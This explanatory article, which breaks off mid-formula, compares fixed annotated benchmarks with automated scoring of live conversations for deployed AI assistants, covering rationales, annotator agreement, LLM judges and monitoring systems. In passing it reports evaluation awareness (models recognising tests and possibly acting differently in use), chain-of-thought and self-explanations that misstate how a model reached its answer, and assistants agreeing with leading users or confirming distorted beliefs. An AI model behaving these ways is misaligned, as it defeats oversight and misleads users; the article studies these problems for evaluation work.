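# Evaluating deployed AI assistants: continual automated metrics versus fixed benchmarks with annotated rationales

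## The two ways of scoring an assistant, and what a rationale is

An AI assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that answers people's questions and carries out tasks for them in conversation. Companies use assistants in customer support, health care, legal services and education, and they need to know how often the answers are right. They have two main ways of finding out. A fixed annotated benchmark is an unchanging set of questions for which experts have written the right answers and the reasons why they are right. In continual automated evaluation, a program scores live conversations, or a sample of them, without a person labeling each one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring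 among the field's open questions.

Both methods can evaluate a deployed assistant, which is everything that real users now rely on, including the language model, the prompts, the tools and the surrounding software. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who work on such products and finds that they judged the whole product. The best-known public benchmarks, by contrast, test only the model.

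### One reply, scored twice

Suppose a customer tells a laptop maker's support assistant that the hinge on her laptop has cracked, and asks whether the warranty covers the repair. The assistant looks up the laptop in the company's records and replies that the repair is covered and free, and that she should open a case so the company can send the part.

To score this reply on a fixed annotated benchmark, the team must already have the question in its set, along with a reference answer and a ground-truth rationale. The reference answer is the one someone recorded in advance as correct, here "covered, no charge". The ground-truth rationale is an expert's recorded explanation of why that answer is right. It might say that the standard warranty runs for two years from delivery, that this laptop arrived fourteen months ago, that a cracked hinge counts as a manufacturing defect unless the laptop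 fell, and that the record shows no damage from a fall. A person or a program can then compare the assistant's verdict with the reference answer, and its stated reasons with the expert's.

When the same question comes from a real customer, there is no reference answer or rationale. The evaluator has the conversation and whatever context the system logged, such as the record the assistant fetched. From these it can compute reference-free metrics, which are scores that need neither. A few lines of code can check some of them, such as whether the reply contains a working link or stays under a length limit. Others require reading the reply, usually with an LLM judge, a language model that the team instructs to grade another system's output. Richards and Wessel (2025) explain in *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants* that such a judge can grade a single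 reply or pick the better of two.

An LLM judge might check whether the warranty reply addresses the customer's question. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from a company that makes evaluation software, warns that a relevance score measures how well the answer fits the question, not whether it is factually correct. The judge might also check whether the reply contradicts the logged record, which can lead to two kinds of error. If the assistant fetched the record of some other laptop, its reply may agree with that record and still be wrong. A judge that accepts this wrong answer as right has made a false pass. If the reply is right but the log omits the delivery date, a strict judge may reject it as unsupported, and marking a right answer as wrong is called a false alarm. Fixed benchmarks produce both errors too, for instance when the company changes its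 warranty terms and nobody updates the reference answer.

### Where the question comes from, and whether anyone has the answer

Practitioners usually sort evaluation into "offline" and "online". *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) classes unit tests and golden sets (fixed questions with approved answers) as offline, and production monitoring as online. A survey, *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), also counts simulations as online, although they involve no real users. The two terms conflate where the questions come from with whether a reference answer exists.

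These can vary independently in real projects. *CARGO* (Chhabra, Patel and Medrano, 2026) describes a technical-support assistant at Dell Technologies with a golden set of 30 questions. For each live question, the method finds the most similar question in the set and uses its approved answer to guide the judge. If no question is similar enough, the method gives no score. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), by contrast, describes a chat model tuned for engagement. Its developers sample conversations from live traffic, keep them as test material, and grade the model's new replies with an LLM judge or with rules.

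| | A reference answer exists | No reference answer exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed questions** | Dell's 30 questions with approved answers; adding experts' reasons would make it a fixed annotated benchmark | Stored user conversations, to which the model writes new replies for a judge or a rule to grade |
| **Live questions** | A customer's question matched to the nearest approved answer, or one that an expert answers afterwards | A judge that checks each warranty reply against the customer's question and the logged record |

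The disagreement between the two methods is mostly between the top-left cell and the bottom-right one. Fixed benchmarks can also be automated. In *TRUEBench* (2025), a fixed benchmark of office tasks, a program does the scoring against checklists. Fixed questions can also be used to test deployed assistants. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini put benchmark questions to the assistants through their own accounts. The answers varied more than those the models gave to isolated requests with no user history. A benchmark score can therefore describe a somewhat different assistant from the one customers use, even when the questions and reference answers are the same.

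### Terms for what a score can and cannot show

Neither method directly measures whether a change to the assistant makes users behave differently. For that, companies run A/B tests, which randomly give some users a new version and compare their behaviour with that of the rest. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) calls these tests the decision standard for changes meant to raise engagement, but says each one uses up traffic and takes several days to produce a result. A/B tests also don't measure whether answers are correct, and a customer who is wrongly told that her repair is free may be pleased with the answer until she is billed.

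Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality people take it to measure. Van der Maden's team separates three decisions that evaluators tend to blur. The construct is the quality they care about, such as helpfulness. The measurement is how they observe it, perhaps through completed tasks or satisfaction ratings. The criterion is the level they accept as good enough. A support team could accurately count the share of warranty chats that end without a further question, but that share would rise both when customers got what they needed and when they gave up.

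Scores also change over time because of drift, which is change in the users' questions, the assistant or the evaluator. If fewer warranty replies pass in April than in March, the company may have launched a laptop with different terms, updated its model or replaced its judge. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it, is a further complication, mainly for tests that are easy to recognize as tests. Rao and colleagues note that some models have shown it, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in use.

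### Two meanings of "rationale"

The expert's four steps about the hinge justify the answer "covered" regardless of who, if anyone, gave it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this kind of explanation as ground-truth argumentation for solving the task, unrelated to how any particular model decides. Experts or paid volunteers can write such justifications. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of them. Some mark the words in a text that support the label, some give reasons in free prose, and some lay out a chain of facts or follow set inference rules. In one free-prose example, the task is to say whether a dog running on a track can also be running around its owner's yard, and the annotator's reason is that people do not usually have a race track in the yard.

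"Rationale" can also mean an account of what led the model to its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so human judgement measures plausibility instead. For much the same reason, annotators cannot write faithful explanations for others to copy.

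A model's rationale can correctly justify an answer and still misreport how the model computed it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers found that one path inside the model estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1.

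Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give reasons for caution about treating this text as the missing record. In one pattern, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Following the written steps literally would give the wrong answer, so something outside them must have produced the right one.

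Even when the steps are sound, the text may not show which of them mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reran a model many times from successive points in its solution to a geometry problem. Two steps read almost alike, both raising the possibility of a mistake. The first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

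Evidence about what caused a model's answer comes from intervening on the model. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), research on chains of thought gets its ground truth mostly by planting a known hint in the prompt and checking for one predefined effect. Jacovi and Goldberg's point about annotators still holds, but experiments can recover some of the causes of an answer, usually one at a time.

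### Right for the wrong reason

The assistant's answer about the hinge repair can be wrong in two ways that checking the verdict would miss. In the first, the assistant tells the customer that she is covered because every laptop the company sells has a three-year warranty, when the term is actually two years. Her laptop is fourteen months old, so "covered" is still correct and the answer passes when compared with the reference answer. Comparing it with the ground-truth rationale exposes the mistake. This matters because the next customer's laptop may be thirty months old, and the same reasoning would then give the wrong verdict.

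In the second case, the assistant correctly cites the two-year rule and the delivery date, but it would have said yes whatever the date, because the customer wrote "it's still under warranty, isn't it?" The assistant's explanation matches the expert's rationale line by line, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. To find it, someone has to change the delivery date in the record and ask the question again.

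How often correct answers rest on bad reasons depends heavily on the model. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models and found flawed reasoning, by its own scoring rule, behind 50 to 69% of correct answers. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than a leading assistant would have. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to spot false definitions of technical terms. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, caught 96.1% of them with its reasoning mode on and 96.2% with it off. Annotators who read its explanations found that it reasoned correctly almost every time with the mode on but made some mistakes with it off, a difference that the detection rates did not show.

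### Why live conversations come without ground truth

Customers' questions are not known in advance, and Chhabra and colleagues argue that a bigger golden set would not solve this because the problem is structural. They treat an answer as a procedure applied to particular values, *a* = *π*(*θ*) ⊕ *ε*. Here *π* is the procedure (find the delivery date, apply the two-year term), *θ* holds the values (this laptop, this date), and *ε* is the wording and layout. The difference between a live answer and a reference answer is then roughly a difference in procedure plus a difference in values. Only the difference in procedure reflects quality. The difference in values is large for every correct answer about another customer's laptop, and a judge that compares the two texts literally cannot distinguish such answers from errors. Even a golden set that covers the kinds of question people ask cannot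 cover every machine they own. Of Dell's 30 items, 23 are general policy answers that mention no particular case or device. Richards and Wessel also observe that users ask follow-up questions about what the assistant has just told them, which a stored dialogue cannot anticipate.

Someone could write the correct answer afterwards, but too few people know it. ChatGPT alone handles over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Most companies have far less traffic, but also far fewer experts. The Dell team's plan for expert labelling covers 400 conversations, with two specialists on each and a third to settle disagreements. That requires at least 800 readings before anyone writes a full justification. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* reports that the NIST study found reliable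 ground truth often unavailable at scale in live operation. Similarly, hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) says reference outputs are usually missing in production, so teams rely on LLM judges. Rationales present a similar problem. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) describes automatic metrics as what researchers use when they have no human rationales.

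Sometimes the team learns the correct answer later, for example by seeing whether the repair centre sends a bill. The team can then compare the assistant's answer with the correct one, but it still has no explanation of why that answer is correct.

Privacy further limits who can annotate conversations. The HBS AI Institute describes a study of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which no member of the research team saw what users had written; language models sorted the messages after personal details were removed. Dell's experts may read conversations, but only after the team removes or scrambles identifiers and replaces free-text descriptions with paraphrases. This protects customers but may also remove evidence. If a paraphrase turns "the hinge cracked when I dropped it" into "hinge damage", the expert can no longer see that the customer dropped the product, which is the detail that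 decides the case.

Some questions have several good answers. The assistant could reasonably say yes to the customer at once, or first ask for a photograph to rule out a fall. Scoring against a single reference answer would favour whichever reply its writer had in mind. Word-matching scores make this worse. Richards and Wessel give an example in which an incorrect reply scores high on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, because it resembles the reference, while a correct reply in different words scores low. A written rationale can help a little, since its writer may give the rule and leave the wording open. It helps less where there is no rule to give. Van der Maden and colleagues report that the team behind Google's NotebookLM tried to judge whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, and found that neither yes-or-no ratings nor graded scales worked.

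## The case for fixed benchmarks with annotated rationales

Many questions people ask an assistant can be answered by applying a rule. For example, a warranty either covers a cracked hinge or it doesn't, and an expert can write down why. For such questions, defenders of fixed benchmarks argue that a team should decide what counts as a correct answer before testing, then ask every version of the assistant the same questions.

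The main benefit of a fixed benchmark is that it lets a team compare versions of an assistant on the same questions with the same scoring. Suppose the laptop maker's support team has 100 annotated questions, and the current version of the assistant passes 79 while a new version passes 84. The team can compare the results question by question, and may find that the new version fixed nine old errors and introduced four new ones, all about refurbished laptops. The five-point rise doesn't show those four errors, but a company that sells many refurbished laptops might hold back the release because of them. In live traffic, the two versions would have answered different customers, and the new one might have scored higher only because it got easier questions.

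Writing the answers first also makes it harder to excuse a bad result. A developer who has spent a month on a new prompt may decide that a reply is good enough even though it never mentions the delivery date. If the rationale already lists stating the delivery date as a necessary step, leaving it out is an error no matter who grades the reply.

The rationale also helps developers find what to fix in the assistant. A wrong verdict on the hinge could come from a lookup fault, such as fetching another laptop's record, or from misapplying the policy by classing the crack as accidental damage. Comparing the assistant's steps with the expert's four shows which fault occurred, which a "fail" alone does not.

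### A small set that exposed a bad prompt change

A fixed set can be useful even when it is small. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, from January 2026, tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three sets of 30 cases. The tasks were producing data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about format or refusal. Each model answered the cases under five versions of the prompt. One version added generic rules after the user's request, as a developer might do expecting them to help everywhere.

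| Passes out of 30 | Original prompt | With generic rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answering from documents | 26 | 9 |
| Qwen, extracting data | 4 | 22 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 20 | 17 |
| Llama, answering from documents | 19 | 22 |
| Llama, extracting data | 0 | 2 |
| Llama, following instructions | 20 | 20 |

A developer who tried the new prompt on a few extraction tasks with Qwen would probably have released it. But the document questions showed that Qwen had started to omit citations or expected facts, or to ignore the instruction about what to do when the documents held no answer. The fall from 26 passes to 9 is too large to attribute to the small number of cases, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two pass rates (70–95% and 17–48%) do not overlap.

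The experiment is modest, though. Most commercial assistants run on much larger models, which may react differently to the same rules. Each model answered each case once per prompt, some cases came from templates, and one person wrote the prompts, cases and checks. The code that checked document answers only looked for a citation marker and certain expected words, so a reply could cite an irrelevant passage and pass. The result supports fixed questions with fixed scoring, but it doesn't show what expert rationales add.

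### How to build the benchmark

The team first chooses questions, drawing on anonymized logs, a list of the tasks the assistant should handle, and what support staff know to be difficult. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends setting a share for each type of request in advance. Its example for a support assistant is 40% orders, 25% returns, 20% product questions, 10% complaints and 5% unrelated requests. It also recommends including near-misses, which are questions that look alike but need different answers, such as how to return a damaged item and how to return an unwanted one. A near-miss for the hinge question would ask about the same crack after a fall.

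Next, the team writes guidelines for the annotators. These must settle points on which sensible people would differ, such as how to mark a step that follows correctly from a wrong one. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of mathematical proofs, required annotators to mark such a step wrong. If step 1 says that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are marked wrong, although the second addition is correct. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of assistants that use tools, applied a similar rule, but only until the assistant corrected its mistake or moved on to something unrelated. Either rule can work, but annotators who follow different rules may disagree about every step after the first error.

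A pilot helps find gaps in the guidelines. Pandit's team marked three responses itself, went through samples with the annotators and then revised the instructions. Annotators may also need testing. *OMIBench* (2026), a set of competition problems with several images each, requires its annotators to reach 80% agreement with experts on 30 practice items before they begin.

Two people then label each item independently, as Fan and colleagues did for their whole benchmark. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), on how agents that operate a computer recover from errors, describes a design in which a second annotator labels only 30% of the cases.

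The team can now measure how well the annotators agree, but it has to allow for luck. If two people each passed 90% of replies at random, they would agree on 82% of them without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators mark two batches of 100 warranty replies and agree on 90 in each:

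| | Batch with mostly correct replies | Batch with half the replies wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 85 | 45 |
| Both say "wrong" | 5 | 45 |
| They disagree (five each way) | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement, *p*ₒ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement, *p*ₑ | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |

Although the annotators agreed on 90% of the replies in the first batch, they agreed on only five wrong replies and disagreed about ten others, so their labels are a poor guide to which replies are wrong. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives the usual rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 indicates substantial agreement and one below 0.4 suggests that the guidelines need rewriting.

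Fan and colleagues report 89.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.767, which implies chance agreement of about 53%. But kappas from different papers aren't always comparable, because researchers can choose how to estimate chance agreement. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), for example, fixes it at 50% on the grounds that each of its images poses a choice between two stages of a process.

Agreement between annotators is also weaker evidence when they start from the same draft labels. Drafts are common because labelling is slow. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers more than 63,000 steps taken by coding agents, so Claude Opus 4.6 proposed labels for the failed runs and two people checked and finalized them. *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026) reports perfect agreement (a kappa of 1) for one set of labels, but both annotators had seen the same machine suggestions, and one annotator was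 a language model.

Fan's annotators had drafts from three models. To test whether the drafts had swayed them, the team had different people label 100 of the conversations again without drafts. The new labels matched the originals on 84% of steps, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the drafts mostly made the work easier. But 84% is five percentage points below the agreement among the original annotators, so the drafts may also have made them agree slightly more often.

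Someone then has to settle the disagreements, a step known as adjudication. Fan's annotators talked them through, while *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* uses a third annotator. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, has three annotators for each item and keeps only the labels that a majority supports. This gives cleaner labels but may throw out the ambiguous cases, which are often the ones an assistant finds hard. The team should calculate kappa before adjudication, because afterwards only one set of labels remains. If two warranty experts disagree about whether a worn hinge is defective, the policy itself may be unclear, and the company has to decide what it means.

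The team then freezes the benchmark by saving the exact questions, answers, rationales and scoring instructions, along with the version of any judge model. It can also store a hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone edits them. A frozen answer can still be wrong or go out of date, so corrections belong in a new, numbered version.

Part of the question set should stay hidden from the assistant's developers. They use the open questions every day to find and fix mistakes, and after enough rounds the prompt may suit those questions and little else. If the pass rate rises from 80% to 95% on the open questions but stays at 80% on the hidden ones, the changes have mostly helped with the questions the developers could see. The hidden questions stop being useful for this comparison if developers start fixing failures on them one by one.

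### What marking the reasoning adds

A professional exam closely resembles an annotated benchmark, with set questions, official answers and experts who mark the reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on Poland's exam for members of its National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters. All three could search statutes and past rulings, and they took the exam after the human candidates, under the same time limits.

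One part of the exam has 50 multiple-choice questions about the law. In the other, candidates read the facts of a dispute and write a reasoned judgment, which the official committee marks out of 100. To pass the written part, candidates need at least 50 points and no fundamental errors.

Karp and colleagues say in their conclusions that factual correctness averaged 72% while legal reasoning stayed below 40%. The 72% matches the average of the multiple-choice scores for GPT-4.1 (74%) and Bielik (70%). Claude ran into a usage limit and submitted only 30 answers, 20 of them right, for a score of 40%, which lowers the average to 61% when included. For the written judgments, the committee gave 37 points to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude and 8 to Bielik. On legal substance, the three averaged about 19 of the 90 available points, or 21%.

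The gap between knowledge and reasoning is therefore large on either calculation, but part of it may come from the format, since picking one of three options is easier than writing a judgment.

The committee's marks for each criterion are more informative than the totals. GPT-4.1 got 18 of 20 points for the construction of its judgment, but all three models got zero of the 30 points for the use of legal provisions. Claude's ruling was largely correct and might well have passed a benchmark that recorded only the verdict, but the argument for it misapplied several provisions and cited some that don't exist.

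Karp's team also had GPT-4o mark the judgments using the criteria and the official answers. It gave GPT-4.1 88 points, Claude 90 and Bielik 85, with each getting 28 of 30 for legal provisions. Its marks for language and style were much closer to the committee's, at least for GPT-4.1 and Claude, which each got 8 out of 10 from GPT-4o and 7 from the committee. GPT-4o seems to have given high marks to judgments that read like competent legal writing.

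Defenders of annotated benchmarks can take this as a reason to have experts mark the reasoning. But it is also a problem for them, because GPT-4o was given the official answers and still missed the errors. A good rationale doesn't help much if the program that applies it can't detect when a reply departs from it. The study used a single case and models that newer ones have since surpassed. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, though its members said the texts were so far below the human candidates' work that knowing this made no difference.

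Some benchmarks label every step of a solution. An early one, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). *Hard2Verify* is far smaller but uses much harder problems. For it, Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent mathematics competition problems and collected 200 proofs from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with 1,860 steps in all. The 52 annotators spent an average of 90 minutes grading each proof and another 63 reviewing it, which came to over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

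The annotations showed the researchers where each proof went wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 proofs were entirely correct. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equality held in general but proved it for only one input. The annotators marked that step as wrong and noted that the equality held at only one point.

*AgentProcessBench* is closer to the work of a deployed assistant. It contains 1,000 runs by five models on tasks that include simulated customer service, and annotators marked each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or wrong. Even in successful runs, between 3.8 and 14% of steps were wrong, depending on the type of task. In the customer-service runs, the first error tended to come late, often when the assistant broke a policy or misread a new request. In one run, the assistant accepted a user's claim without checking it.

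Fan and colleagues don't report how long their labeling took. As a rough guide, *Counsel* (2026) reports about 20 minutes per conversation for a similar customer-service test, where annotators checked errors that judge models had already flagged.

A team can compare a question's rationale with the reply of any version of the assistant, but step labels apply only to the reply they were written for. When the assistant changes, it writes new steps that nobody has labelled. For this reason, *Hard2Verify* and *AgentProcessBench* mainly test automatic graders. A team can look for a grader that agrees with the human labels and then use it on new replies. The best of the 20 models on *AgentProcessBench*, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It correctly located the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs.

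### Questions that nobody foresaw

The main objection to fixed benchmarks is that they cover only what their writers thought of. Suppose the company starts to sell a laptop with a detachable keyboard, and customers ask whether the keyboard has its own warranty. If the benchmark doesn't include that question, the assistant could pass every item and still answer customers incorrectly every time they ask it.

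Defenders reply that the set can grow to include mistakes the assistant has made in use. When the assistant fails on a question, an expert writes a reference answer and a rationale, and every later version has to answer that question. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends adding several similar cases for each failure and recording where each case came from.

Adding questions to a benchmark makes its scores less comparable over time, and comparability was the main reason for fixing the questions. Suppose the old version of an assistant passed 80 of the original 100 questions, and the team adds 20 that it got wrong in use. The new version passes 84 of the original questions and 12 of the added ones. Its score is 96 out of 120, which is still 80%, although it did better on the original questions and got most of the added ones right.

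The team can avoid this by keeping the original 100 as a fixed core and reporting the additions separately. It can also run the old version on all 120 questions, if the supplier still offers the underlying model. Research benchmarks have the same problem. *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* describes a set that began with 80 queries and later grew, but some of its secondary analyses still use a subset of 26 from before the expansion.

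Even a separate score for the added questions can mislead. The team chose those questions because the old version had failed them, so its recorded score on them is zero. But an assistant's answers vary, and the old version might get some right on a second attempt. A rise from 0 to 12 would then overstate the improvement. Running both versions several times on the added questions gives a fairer comparison.

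The reply also depends on somebody noticing the failure. A customer who is wrongly told that her keyboard isn't covered may buy another one, and then the company never learns that it has a case to add.

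## The case for automated scoring of live conversations

A program that scores live conversations can assess the exchange about the detachable keyboard even if the customer never notices the wrong answer or complains about it. Nobody has to think of the question beforehand, because it comes from a customer.

Advocates of live scoring argue that a pre-release test starts to go out of date as soon as people use the assistant. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), a proposal for monitoring whether AI systems comply with European law, uses the term "compliance fiction" for the belief that a system that passed at time *t*₀ still complies at *t*₀ + *n*. Even if the software hasn't changed, users may have begun to ask for things the testers didn't expect. A sample of this week's conversations contains those requests, and a team can score it within hours because no expert has to write the answers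 first.

Live scoring can also cover enough conversations to find rare failures. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude on whether they might distort the user's beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a story of persecution. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, so a random sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of containing one.

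### From the log to an alert

Suppose the laptop maker's assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day. The team draws a random sample of 1,000 so that the results describe the traffic as a whole. It can add conversations that look suspicious, but it has to count them separately because they would pull the pass rate down. Dropbox does something similar for Dash, its workplace search assistant, as Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia (2025) explain in *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale*. Dropbox runs the scoring in the background, so it doesn't delay replies.

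Next, a program removes names, addresses and serial numbers. If it replaces each serial number with a consistent code, a judge can still tell whether the reply concerns the right laptop. Sharma's team went further and used Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and summarizes them, to study patterns without reading the raw text.

The program then collects the context the assistant had when it replied: its instructions, the record it fetched, its tool results and the warranty policy in force that day. If the company shortened its warranty on Monday, a judge given only the new policy will mark last week's correct answers as wrong.

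Fixed checks run before the LLM judge because they cost almost nothing. They test whether the reply has the required format, whether it cites a document the assistant actually fetched, and whether a tool returned an error. At Dropbox, the LLM judge receives the question, the answer and the source material, and must explain its scores. In one example from Kulkarni and colleagues, an answer gets 4 for factual accuracy but only 1 for citations because it refers to a source that wasn't in the context.

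The team should then break the results down by question type. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 conversations are about detachable keyboards, and the number of those that pass falls from 36 to 20. The overall pass rate drops by only 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while the rate for keyboards falls from 90% to 50%.

An alert goes out when a score crosses a threshold. Dropbox tracks its scores over periods such as one, six and 24 hours. Scores over a short period reveal a broken search index quickly but produce more false alarms, because they cover fewer conversations.

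Finally, doubtful cases go to people. Dussert proposes using several judges and having a person decide whenever the spread of their scores, *σ*, reaches a set limit, *ε*. This works only if the judges disagree, so people should also read some cases on which all of them agreed. *RAGAL* (2026), which describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency, shows why. The first scoring instructions compared the assistant's answers with what a human operator had done. The assistant could only suggest steps, while the operator had carried them out, and the judge marked this difference as a fault. The team discovered that the resulting hallucination rate of 60% was spurious when people checked 20 of the verdicts.

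People can also learn from low scores that turn out to be right. At Dropbox, poorly rated live conversations revealed problems that synthetic test sets had often missed, such as failed searches in rare file formats and truncated prompts. The team added such cases to its next fixed dataset.

### Signals that need no reference answer

A judge that has no reference answer needs other evidence. Five kinds are common, and a judge using any one of them will accept some wrong answers.

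| Signal | What it can show | A wrong answer that gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Support in retrieved documents | Whether the text or record the assistant fetched backs each claim | "Covered", based on another customer's laptop |
| Contradiction of known facts | Whether the reply conflicts with something the company holds to be true | A false claim about a product missing from the company's database |
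| Consistency across repeated answers | Whether the assistant reaches the same verdict when a program asks again | The same mistake every time |
| Explicit user feedback | What users say they thought of the reply, through ratings or complaints | An error that pleases the customer |
| Implicit behaviour | Whether users rephrase, correct the assistant or give up | An error that the customer accepts |

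*Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of assistants that answer questions about company documents, separates correctness (whether the reply contains the expected answer) from faithfulness (whether the available evidence supports the reply's claims). Only faithfulness can be measured without a reference answer, but a faithful reply can still be wrong if its evidence is the record for a different laptop or an old help page that promises a three-year warranty. *When Context Misleads* (2026) addresses this problem within the assistant by proposing a method for a model to weigh retrieved text against the user's request and its own memory instead of always relying on the text.

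A check for contradictions would catch the old help page if the product database gives the term as two years. The two checks treat missing information differently. If neither the documents nor the database mentions keyboards, a claim about keyboards fails the support check because nothing backs it, but passes the contradiction check because nothing conflicts with it.

For the consistency check, a program asks the assistant the same question several times with the same context. Suppose the assistant answers "covered" seven times and "not covered" three times. Only one verdict can be right, so at least three replies are wrong. In general, if the most common verdict appears *k* times in *n* replies, at least *n* − *k* are wrong. The check gives no upper limit on the number of wrong replies, because the assistant could give the same wrong verdict every time.

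User feedback comes from outside the assistant, which makes it valuable, but explicit feedback is scarce. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers also used a language model to look for pleasure or annoyance in the developers' next messages, and it found one or the other in about 8% of turns. Human labels matched the model's for 75% of a sample of 150 messages.

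Users can also rate bad replies highly. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

Implicit behaviour is more plentiful and harder to read. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort negative reactions into four kinds: the user rephrases the request, says that the reply was wrong, says how to correct it, or asks for something it left out. *TRACE* (2026) combines such signs into one score,

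*c* = max (*w* × *conf*)

where *conf* is the detector's confidence that a sign is present and *w* is the weight of that sign: 1.0 for explicit signs, 0.8 for strong implicit ones and 0.5 for weaker ones. The system investigates a conversation if *c* reaches 0.7 or if there is any explicit sign. A strong implicit sign therefore needs a confidence of at least 0.875. Weaker signs never trigger an investigation, however many there are, because the formula takes the largest value and doesn't add them up.

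*TRACE* counts an abrupt end to a conversation as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction. But *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) notes that people often stop writing once they have what they wanted, and it found praise in only 1.25% of user messages.

Even searching users' words directly for dissatisfaction has had limited success. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that disappointed them. About 18% of the 824 user messages followed such a reply. The best detection methods reached an average precision of about 33%, compared with about 18% for flagging at random. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a disappointing reply, averaged over strict and loose thresholds. In one false alarm, GPT-5.1 misclassified a change of topic as displeasure.

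### Live inspection at a food-delivery company

In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe one of the most thorough live scoring systems. It evaluates a customer-service assistant that handles refunds, missing items and late orders for the food-delivery company Keeta in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. The assistant originally ran on GPT-5.4. The team trained a smaller model, CARE-31B, to replace it, and for several months each model served part of the traffic.

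A separate frontier model continuously inspects CARE-31B's conversations and ranks them by how suspicious they look. The system can fully analyze only some of them, so it selects the most suspicious ones, some borderline ones, and some that look harmless or belong to rare types. Without the last group, it would keep finding only the kinds of failures it can already detect.

The analysis must identify what the customer wanted, what the assistant did and which rule it broke, if any, with evidence from the log for each conclusion. A second reviewer then labels the conversation bad, expected or inconclusive. Both steps are blind to the assistant's version and to any earlier scores for the conversation. A case counts as a confirmed failure only if it also has a single identifiable turn where the conversation went wrong.

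The confirmed-bad rate is

*R* = *B* / *Q*

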